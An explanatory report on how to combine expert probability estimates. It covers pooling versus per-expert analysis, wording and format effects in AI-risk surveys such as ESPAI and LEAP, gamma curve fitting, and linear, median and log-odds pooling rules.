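# Aggregating expert probability estimates: pooling versus modelling individual responses

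## Expert probability surveys and the two ways to use their answers

In an expert probability survey, specialists give numerical estimates of unknowns, such as whether an ocean current will collapse, what a new type of nuclear reactor will cost, or whether artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe this century. Elicitation is the planned collection of such judgments. It helps most when a decision cannot wait for further research. But the engineer Granger Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate and energy for decades, warns that it is not a cheap substitute for doing the research (Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides).

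After collecting the answers, an analyst can either pool them into one probability or distribution, or analyse them at the individual level. Individual-level analysis keeps each expert's answers together and computes a result for each expert before comparing or summarising the results. The same data can lead to quite different conclusions depending on whether the analyst first merges the answers or first computes each expert's result.

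### Probabilities, odds and distributions

A subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something, given all the evidence that person has. For example, a volcanologist might give a 20% chance of an eruption within ten years. Subjective probabilities must still follow the laws of probability, so the same volcanologist must give an 80% chance of no eruption in that period. According to Morgan, subjective probabilities should converge on the observed frequencies when there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events.

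Words are a poor replacement for numerical probabilities. Members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to verbal labels proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they assigned to "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude, and the ranges for "likely" and "not likely" overlapped.

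The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The conversion matters most near zero. Probabilities of 0.1% and 1% are only 0.9 percentage points apart, but their odds differ about tenfold.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, so the median of 1%, 5% and 30% is 5%. It can be far from the mean, because a minority of high answers raises the mean without changing the median. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

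For a quantity such as a cost or a date, surveys often ask for quantiles, which are values that the expert expects the outcome to fall below with a stated probability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave 9% as the 25th percentile and 18% as the 50th. That expert therefore saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

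Enough quantiles trace out a probability distribution, which gives a probability to every range of outcomes. Morgan builds one by asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport takes. The colleague first puts the maximum at 45 minutes, then recalls a trip that took 60 and raises it to 65. The colleague puts the minimum at 25 to 30 minutes, then gives a 98% probability that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and a 65% probability that it takes more than 40. That leaves 35% of the distribution below 40 minutes, so the median lies between 40 and 60. Morgan asks for the best guess last because people who begin with one number tend to adjust too little away from it.

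### Two panels, one 20%

Suppose two panels, each with ten experts, estimate the probability of a particular disaster by 2100. In the first panel, all ten experts say 20%. In the second, five say 1% and five say 39%. Both panels have a mean and median of 20% (the second panel's median is the midpoint between 1% and 39%), so a reader who sees only these summaries cannot tell the panels apart.

But nobody in the second panel believes the probability is 20%. Morgan likewise warns that if experts work from very different models of the science, combining their full distributions may produce one that doesn't adequately represent anyone's judgment. He generally prefers to show the range of judgments.

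The second panel's 20% also depends heavily on whom the organisers invited. If they had replaced one expert who said 39% with one who said 1%, the median would have dropped from 20% to 1%, and the mean to about 16%. This is a problem for elicitations of Morgan's type, where the organisers choose experts to cover the major perspectives in a field and do not try to draw a representative sample.

The 20% figure can still be useful. Someone who has to act today, and has no reason to trust one half of the second panel over the other, may reasonably treat the two panels alike. The difference between them matters when there is time for more research. Research that showed one half of the second panel to be right would move the figure to 1% or 39%, and the experts could help identify what research would do this. The first panel's answers don't indicate what to research first.

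### Rows and columns

Reporting the standard deviation would distinguish these two panels, since it is zero in the first and 19 percentage points in the second, but it would not explain why the second panel is split. To explain that, an analyst needs the experts' other answers and a record of which answers came from the same person.

The survey data form a table with one row per expert and one column per question. Pooling summarises each column first and uses those summaries in any further calculation, while individual-level analysis starts with calculations within each row. An invented example shows how far the results can differ. Three experts each give a probability for a global catastrophe caused by AI and another for a global catastrophe from any cause, and the analyst wants to know AI's share of the total.

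| | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share, along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Expert 3 | 12% | 60% | 20% |
| Median of the column | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Pooling each column before dividing gives AI a share of 10% divided by 15%, or 67%, while calculating each expert's share first gives a median of 20%. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and only the second describes what the middle expert in this table believes about AI's share.

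LEAP's ninth survey wave, which ran in May and June 2026, took the row-first approach. Respondents gave both probabilities for a world in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organisers computed each respondent's ratio and then took the median, which was 67%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Dividing the column medians, 10% and 15%, would also have given 67%, but nobody could have known that the two methods agreed without computing the individual ratios.

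The column summaries sometimes contradict each other, as well as differing from the rows. In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) give a case with three people and three yes-or-no propositions: p, "if p then q", and q.

| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

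Majority voting can lead a group to accept p, accept that p implies q, and reject q, even when each member's views are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members equally, and decide each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. Every such procedure fails to produce a complete and consistent group view for some set of votes on linked propositions. Martini and Sprenger conclude that the logical links between propositions cause the problem, and they describe related impossibility results for probabilities. These difficulties don't arise with a single isolated question.

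Working along rows requires each respondent to have answered enough of the questions. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had 2,778 participants, and its organisers kept it short by giving most questions to only some of them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the survey covered 39 tasks AI might learn to do, but each respondent saw only four. That gives around 250 estimates per task, which is plenty for summarising a column, but it leaves most of each row empty, and no later analysis can recover how one person would have answered the other 35.

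### Four reasons for a split

The five experts who answered 1% and the five who answered 39% may disagree because one group knows something the other does not, such as an unpublished test result. Disagreement of this kind should shrink once everyone has seen the same evidence.

Other differences remain because experts hold different pictures of how the world works. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague to his interviews who has just reviewed the literature and can point out that an answer conflicts with another group's published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changes the answer, so the conflict came from a gap in information. More often the expert knows the work well and discounts it, for example because they doubt how the group calibrates its instrument. That disagreement is structural, meaning that it comes from a different picture of the world and so affects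 the expert's answers to many questions in a linked way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a much longer test of the same distinction. The institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, most of them superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and 11 people concerned about it. For eight weeks in 2023 they read shared material, argued, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

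The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. But because the gap persisted, missing information is unlikely to explain most of it, though the organisers allow that motives unrelated to evidence may have played a part. An analyst who saw only the two groups' forecasts of AI capability would have reported near-perfect agreement, because both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. But their median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

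*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts disagreements about AI risk into five types. For existential risk, it classes about 40% of root disagreements as disputes over causal models and about 19% as disputes over facts, which also suggests that people often disagree because they have different pictures of the world.

A split can also arise because people have read the question differently. One LEAP item asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of recent AI progress. The report originally presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, traces this mistake in detail. Someone might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect the panel to settle on "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. That person should put the probability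 of the panel settling on "rapid" at about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The share of panelists who will choose "rapid", which the item asked for, is different from both of these probabilities.

At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the item. Respondents can also give the same answer for different reasons. As titotal notes, one may say 50% because they are uncertain about AI, and another because they think the panel is likely to vote at random. The institute corrected its wording and replied that the error had no large effect on its main findings. That seems fair, since the item was one of 18, though it was also one of the few about AI progress in general.

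Finally, some answers are careless or rounded. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help attackers. One expert seems to have ignored the baseline value for the quantity being estimated and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every task in a series, although estimates generally rose with task difficulty. This may or may not have been a lapse, and it is visible only when that expert's answers are compared across tasks, because each one could look ordinary beside other experts' answers for the same task.

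Rounding is far more common. The working paper *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* documents that answers on a percentage scale cluster at multiples of 5 and 10 in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In the published version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) report that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. This is somewhat reassuring for surveys about small risks, where rounding distorts answers most. Rounding 0.4% to 1% more than doubles the stated risk, while rounding 50.4% to 50% barely changes it. Each person's rounding habits also stayed fairly stable from one wave of the survey to the next, so an analyst who has each respondent's full set of answers can estimate how coarsely that person rounds.

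Any of these four causes could produce the same ten numbers, and a single column of answers isn't enough to tell which one did. The right treatment depends on the cause. Averaging can cancel some careless errors and combine scattered information. If the experts were answering different questions, their average has no clear meaning. If they hold different pictures of the world, the average falls between their positions, at a value that none of them may find plausible.

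### When nobody can keep score

This would matter less in weather forecasting. If one forecaster puts the daily chance of rain at 1% and another at 39%, a few weeks of weather will usually show who is right. Forecasts of a catastrophe cannot be tested repeatedly in this way. If 2100 arrives without the disaster that the second panel considered, the evidence will favour the low group by a factor of only about 1.6, because the low group gave that outcome 99% and the high group gave it 61%. If the disaster does happen, the evidence for the high group will be much stronger, but it will come too late to use.

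Experts also tend to disagree more where records are missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see the group's responses in between. Risks with more disagreement included misalignment (AI systems that pursue unintended goals), dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power. These risks have no historical base rates, so it is hard to judge calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often events occur. Decisions about them may still be needed soon. The same experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

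Organisers can score experts on nearer questions instead, and most of the nearer questions in the adversarial collaboration will resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a good record on those questions should increase trust in an expert's forecasts for 2100. Morgan cautions that extensive knowledge of a subject may provide little basis for prediction, and that this doubt grows the more outcomes depend on how individuals and societies behave.

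## How question wording and format shape the answers

Some apparent disagreement between experts can come from the wording or format of the question. Experts may read the same words differently, and one expert may give different numbers when asked the same question in two forms. In small panels, experts can catch misreadings by talking to each other. Large surveys usually don't allow this, but they have enough respondents to try several wordings and measure how much the answers change.

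### Three procedures for small panels

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA all begin with private estimates so that experts don't just follow the most senior person. They differ in how the experts then exchange views and in who produces the final figure.

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. In a classic Delphi study, the experts stay anonymous and never meet. Each sends estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who returns a summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and some of the arguments. The experts revise in private, and after two or more rounds the facilitator reports the last round's median. The facilitator keeps every answer, but the feedback can move estimates toward the middle before the last round. In the split panel described earlier, a facilitator who reported only the median would be telling all ten experts that the group's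 view is 20%. A narrower spread of answers in the next round could reflect persuasion, or just reluctance to be the outlier.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) usually brings the experts together in a workshop. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits for the quantity, then a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's figures, shows all the curves side by side, and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on a single distribution, which should describe what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This last step removes individual differences by design. The initial curves remain on file, but they don't show what each expert believed after hearing the others.

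IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For an uncertain quantity, each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The facilitator shares the answers without names, and the group discusses the evidence and the meaning of the question, without having to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually with equal weights.

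IDEA suits individual-level analysis best because it keeps each expert's answers separate until the final calculation, which analysts can redo or skip. Analysts can also compare the two rounds to see which experts changed their answers. If an expert's answer changes sharply after the group clarifies a definition, much of the original disagreement probably came from a misreading. However, second-round answers are no longer independent of one another.

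### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the survey of AI researchers described earlier, had no discussion stage. Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes two substitutes. Before the survey, test respondents took it while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. In the survey itself, random subsets of respondents received different versions of a question.

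In one comparison of question formats, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the "fixed-probabilities" form). They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years (the "fixed-years" form). Either form yields three points on a curve of probability over time, and a perfectly consistent person would give points on the same curve both ways.

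Researchers can ask for forecasts of any uncertain quantity in more than one format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, distinguish a probability format, in which forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, from a quantile format, in which they give the values that correspond to stated probabilities.

The ESPAI respondents were not consistent in this sense. The most widely cited milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and published the raw answers for each form:

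| Question about all tasks | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. On the fixed-years form, the median answer for 20 years was only 30%, and the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same twofold gap after fitting curves to the answers and pooling them, with a 50% chance after 17 years on one form and 34 on the other.

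The gap was just as clear for a much narrower milestone, the automation of retail sales work. The median respondent to the fixed-years form gave it a 50% chance by 2043, but only about 15% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities form put the 50% point in 2043 or later.

This is a framing effect, meaning that answers change when the same question is put differently. The fixed-years form also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, found that the question form affected answers to every forecasting question, as well as answers in pilot studies, and dealt with this by averaging over the two forms. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also gave some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.

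One plausible cause is that the two forms make different answers easy to give. Someone who doubts that a milestone will ever arrive can type 0% on the fixed-years form, but has to name a date by which it is 90% likely on the fixed-probabilities form. Some respondents apparently responded by typing enormous numbers. When the question was about automating every occupation, the mean answer for the 90% point was about a million years, while the median was 100 years. Such extreme answers inflate the mean, so percentiles describe the responses better.

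### All tasks and all occupations

ESPAI also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

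The raw answers differ just as much. On the fixed-years form, respondents' median estimate of the chance of automating all occupations within 20 years was 2%, compared with 30% for all tasks. In the occupations group, an answer of 30% was at the 85th percentile.

The two sets of questions differed in more than one word, so that word may not explain the whole gap. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Respondents in the occupations group had first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Picturing a particular job that is hard to automate could easily have pushed the final date back. Random assignment shows that the differences together changed the answers, but identifying which ones mattered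 would require further versions that each change one element.

In a third approach, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating those rates, with no allowance for acceleration, gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, which is close to the direct forecast for tasks (24 years) and far from the one for occupations (93 years).

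Readers mostly see the forecast from only one of the two wordings. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two forecasts; six of these gave only the tasks figure and one gave both. He therefore recommends a single headline that gives tasks and occupations equal weight, which puts the 50% point at 2073. This prevents cherry-picking, but 2073 is a compromise that neither group's answers support. The range he shows around it also mixes differences between people with differences between questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that "purists" might call expert opinion here undefined or unstable, but replies that earlier analyses had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects merging on principle would have to split those as well.

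### Fitting a curve to three answers

Merging the two date forms takes an extra step, because nobody can directly average a list of years with a list of probabilities. Grace and colleagues first turned each respondent's three answers into a complete curve showing the probability of the milestone by every future year. They used the gamma distribution, for which the probability by time t is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, integrating from 0 to t/θ.

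Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The analyst can adjust only k, which sets the shape of the curve, and θ, which stretches it in time. Two adjustable numbers are enough to fit the curve through two points, but fitting it through three generally requires a third number.

Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 110 years. Only one gamma curve passes through both points, and it reaches 50% at about 33 years. If the respondent also gave a 50% chance within 15 years, no gamma curve can match all three answers. The fitted curve will miss at least one of them, and which one depends on how the software does the fitting.

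The original analysis chose the curve with the smallest total squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities. This method treats a miss of five percentage points near 50% the same as one near 99%. Adamczewski shows that in difficult cases the curve often matched two answers exactly and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.98%. The miss is only ten percentage points, but it changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, though the typical fit was acceptable.

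Adamczewski tried two ways to improve the fits. One kept the gamma curve but scored it with log loss, a rule that heavily penalises a curve for being nearly certain when the respondent was not. The other used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the pooled forecast much. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

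Averaging explains much of this. The pooled curve is the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Among the 1,714 people who answered the question about all tasks, one person's ten-point error moves that mean by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if 15% of respondents made ten-point errors in the same direction for the same year, the mean would move by only 1.5 points.

So a poor fit has little effect on this kind of pool but distorts an individual expert's estimates a lot. An analyst who wants to compare experts' odds, or multiply one expert's probabilities together, should use the three original answers or a curve that passes through them.

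### Percentages, and one chance in X

Rewording mattered less for ESPAI's questions about extinction. Each respondent received one of three versions. The median was 5% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment described earlier, and also 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% for the version limited to the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems.

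Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than the general case, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Much of the doubling comes from round numbers. Many respondents answered exactly 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% crosses one half. That share was 51% in the loss-of-control group and 47% in the general group. With 661 and 1,321 people in the two groups, the four-point difference could be chance.

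All respondents were also given a fourth question, in which they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the mean of 16.2% for the general extinction question. Requiring the figures to add up to 100% may have lowered the highest answers.

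Grace concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to the wording. This holds for the four questions used, but all of them asked for a percentage. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported the effect of changing the format. In their survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, participants first saw a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

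The follow-up gave participants both a new answer format and a list of mostly tiny probabilities, and either could have lowered their answers. Separating the two effects would require randomly assigning participants to four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. The result also does not show that the lower figure is closer to what people believe. A percentage box may draw people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while examples such as a lightning strike and a future president may draw them toward odds of one in millions.

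Grace doubts that the result undermines the ESPAI answers. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave figures far above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

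The last point is the most persuasive, because people who have thought hard about a question should depend less on the answer box. The rounding argument is weaker because it holds only if respondents have a number in mind before they see the box, and the college graduates, who also said 5%, don't seem to have had one. The answer format may well affect AI researchers less than the public, but a result from the public can't show how much less.

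### A forecast of the panel's own votes

The disputed item in the 2025 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) raises a different problem, because its answers were not probabilities of the event most readers cared about. The three-and-a-half-page item first asked what percentage of panellists would pick slow, moderate or rapid AI progress in 2030 as the best match. It then described the three scenarios at length and, as titotal notes, did not repeat the question at the end. Murphy and colleagues first presented the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. The corrected text calls it the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose that scenario.

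Vote shares and probabilities can differ widely, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory almost certain. In LEAP's case the best answer even depends on the scoring rule, as titotal points out, and few people will work it out in the middle of a long survey. A panellist might think there is a 23% chance that 90% of the panel will pick "rapid" and a 77% chance that 20% will. If the score depends on the squared error, as it did in LEAP, the panellist's best answer is the weighted average, about 36%. If it depended on the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

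The organisers asked about the panel's vote because votes can be counted in 2030, whereas a statement about whether progress was "rapid" can't be scored objectively. Karger also argued that even if a panellist will vote "rapid" whatever happens, it is useful to know how they expect their peers to vote. titotal accepts the need for scoreable questions, but replies that one number can't separate a panellist's view of AI from their view of the panel. titotal proposes asking for a plain probability for each scenario, then one or two scoreable questions about the vote.

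Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with first catching the mistake, also objected to the options. Even the slow scenario had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, so no option described the view of a respondent who expected less. The organisers reply that "best matching" covers slower worlds too. The wording does allow that, but an ambitious lowest option may still shift people's sense of what counts as normal progress.

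A later LEAP wave, run in April and May 2026, asked for a probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that panellists gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. These answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel's judgment, but the wording no longer conflates a probability with a share of votes.

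If some panellists in 2025 answered the question as written and others gave their own probability of rapid progress, two people with identical beliefs could have written 36% and 23%. That difference would look like disagreement. The survey didn't also ask for panellists' own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can tell how much of the published spread comes from people interpreting the question differently.

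### What random assignment can measure

ESPAI's design allows this kind of measurement because it assigns question wordings to respondents at random. Optimists and pessimists are then divided about evenly between the groups, so a systematic gap between large groups must come from the question.

In the answers about all tasks, the gap between the two question forms was much smaller than the spread among people who saw the fixed-years form. For a date 20 years away, the median probability was 30% on the fixed-years form, while the fixed-probabilities answers imply a median of 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Among people who saw the fixed-years form, the 15th and 85th percentiles were 4% and 75%, a gap of 71 points. If the answers in both groups were normally distributed and equally spread, the form of the question would account for less than a tenth of the total variance, but this figure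 is rough because the real answers are skewed.

The form of the question can therefore move a headline date by 17 years and still explain little of the spread between researchers. The remaining spread within each group includes real disagreement, careless answers and any distortion that affects both forms equally. Random assignment can't detect that distortion or show which form comes closest to what people believe.

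The effect of question format can also mislead an analysis of individual responses. To reduce confusion, ESPAI gave each respondent the same form of date question throughout. Respondents on the fixed-years form therefore tended to give later dates across milestones, and structural disagreement among experts would produce the same pattern. An analyst who looked for groups of like-minded experts without knowing which form each had received might find an "early" school and a "late" school that were products of random assignment. Analysing the two forms separately, or including the form as a variable, avoids this. Neither method shows how a particular person would have answered the other form. To learn that, the organisers would have to give both forms to some of the same people, preferably weeks apart.

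## Rules for combining single probabilities

The usual rules for combining several experts' probabilities for a single event are the linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The choice of rule matters most when the probabilities are small.

### Three rules and their arithmetic

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

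Here pᵢ is expert i's probability, and the weights wᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%. If the third epidemiologist works on other diseases, an analyst might use weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which gives 46%.

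*Average probabilities, not log odds* (Mennen, 2021) describes one situation in which the linear pool is exactly right. The analyst believes that one expert has a sound model and that the others add nothing useful, but can't tell which expert has it. The probability of the event is then the average of the experts' probabilities, weighted by each expert's chance of being the one with the sound model.

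The median of the epidemiologists' answers is 60%. The median resists extreme answers, but it also discards most of the information people gave. If the lowest answer had been 0.001% instead of 20%, the median would still be 60%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root. With weights, the formula is

P/(1 − P) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

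The epidemiologists' odds are 0.25, 1.5 and 2.33. Their product is 0.875, and its cube root is 0.956, which converts to a probability of 48.9%. The rationale is that evidence multiplies odds. Anyone's odds triple, for example, after a test result that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to averaging quantities of evidence.

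The two means barely differ for the epidemiologists, but they come apart when an answer is near zero.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 70% | 50% | 60% | 48.9% |
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| Five at 1%, five at 39% | 20% | 20% | 7.4% |

When the lower answer in the second row falls tenfold, the arithmetic mean drops by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds drops to about a third of its value. The geometric mean's sensitivity to the difference between 1% and 0.1% is desirable if the low expert has real inside knowledge, but not if that expert is simply overconfident.

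The last row shows the split panel from the start of the report. Its median would be 7.4% instead of 20% if the analyst averaged the log odds of the two middle answers.

Each mean also matches a particular rule for scoring forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and an aggregator could report one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), the random choice has an expected penalty of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 30%, cuts both penalties by 0.04, and no other report guarantees as large a cut. Under log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves more generally that each scoring rule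 has its own matching pool. An analyst who cares about distinguishing 0.01% from 1% has a reason to prefer both log loss and the geometric mean of odds.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

Under the geometric mean of odds, one answer of 0% among a thousand makes the pooled probability 0%, because the formula multiplies the odds together and 0% has odds of zero. One answer of 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur, the result is undefined. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid the problem by including only experts who give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

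In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 15th percentile of the answers about machines doing every task within ten years was 0%. A plain geometric mean over all those respondents would therefore be 0%, whatever the others answered.

The usual fix is to replace 0% with a small number, but the result can depend heavily on which number is used. If one expert says 10% and another says 0%, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pool of 3.2%, replacing it with 0.1% gives 1.0%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 0.3%. Replacing 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% also makes a respondent who wrote 99.9% count as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Because many people round small probabilities to zero, an analyst who uses this rule on survey data should publish the result for several replacement values.

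In a panel of 100, one person's 0% can lower the arithmetic mean by at most one percentage point. When the event is rare, a very high estimate distorts the mean more than a zero does. If 99 people say 0.1% and one careless respondent types 100%, the mean is 1.1%, eleven times what nearly everyone believes.

### Merging events and sharing evidence

The linear pool gives the same answer whether an analyst merges events before or after pooling. If two outcomes can't both happen, the pooled probability that one or the other occurs equals the sum of their pooled probabilities, because averaging preserves sums.

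The geometric mean of odds lacks this property. Mennen supposes that exactly one of three events must occur, and that each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. The shortfall grows as the experts disagree more. If each expert gives a different event 98% and the other two 1% each, the rule gives each event 14.6%, for a total of 44%. The median does worse, giving each event 1%, for a total of 3%.

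The logarithmic pool repairs this by working on the whole list of outcomes at once. It gives each outcome x the value

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is whatever constant makes the total 1. With only two outcomes, "happens" and "doesn't happen", it is identical to the geometric mean of odds. With the three rival events it gives each one a third. But the answer now depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. When each expert is 98% sure of a different event, the first event gets 14.6% if the survey asks about it alone and 33.3% if the survey lists all three. Mennen objects that a forecast shouldn't change because of which other questions were on the form.

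In exchange, the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling, a property with the name "external Bayesianity". The proof is short. Let L(x) be the probability of seeing the evidence if outcome x is true, and suppose all the experts agree on L. By Bayes' rule, each expert's new probability for x is proportional to Pᵢ(x)L(x). Pooling the updated probabilities gives something proportional to

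[P₁(x)L(x)]^w₁ × … × [Pₙ(x)L(x)]^wₙ = L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

The weights add up to 1, so the first factor on the right is L(x). The right side is therefore the original pool multiplied by L(x), which is what an analyst gets by pooling first and updating afterwards. Both versions must total 1 over all outcomes, so they are equal.

The linear pool fails this test. Suppose the experts at 1% and 10% both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Their probabilities rise to 8.3% and 50%, which average 29.2%. Pooling first gives 5.5%, which the same evidence raises to 34.4%. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit such a gap by choosing when to release the evidence.

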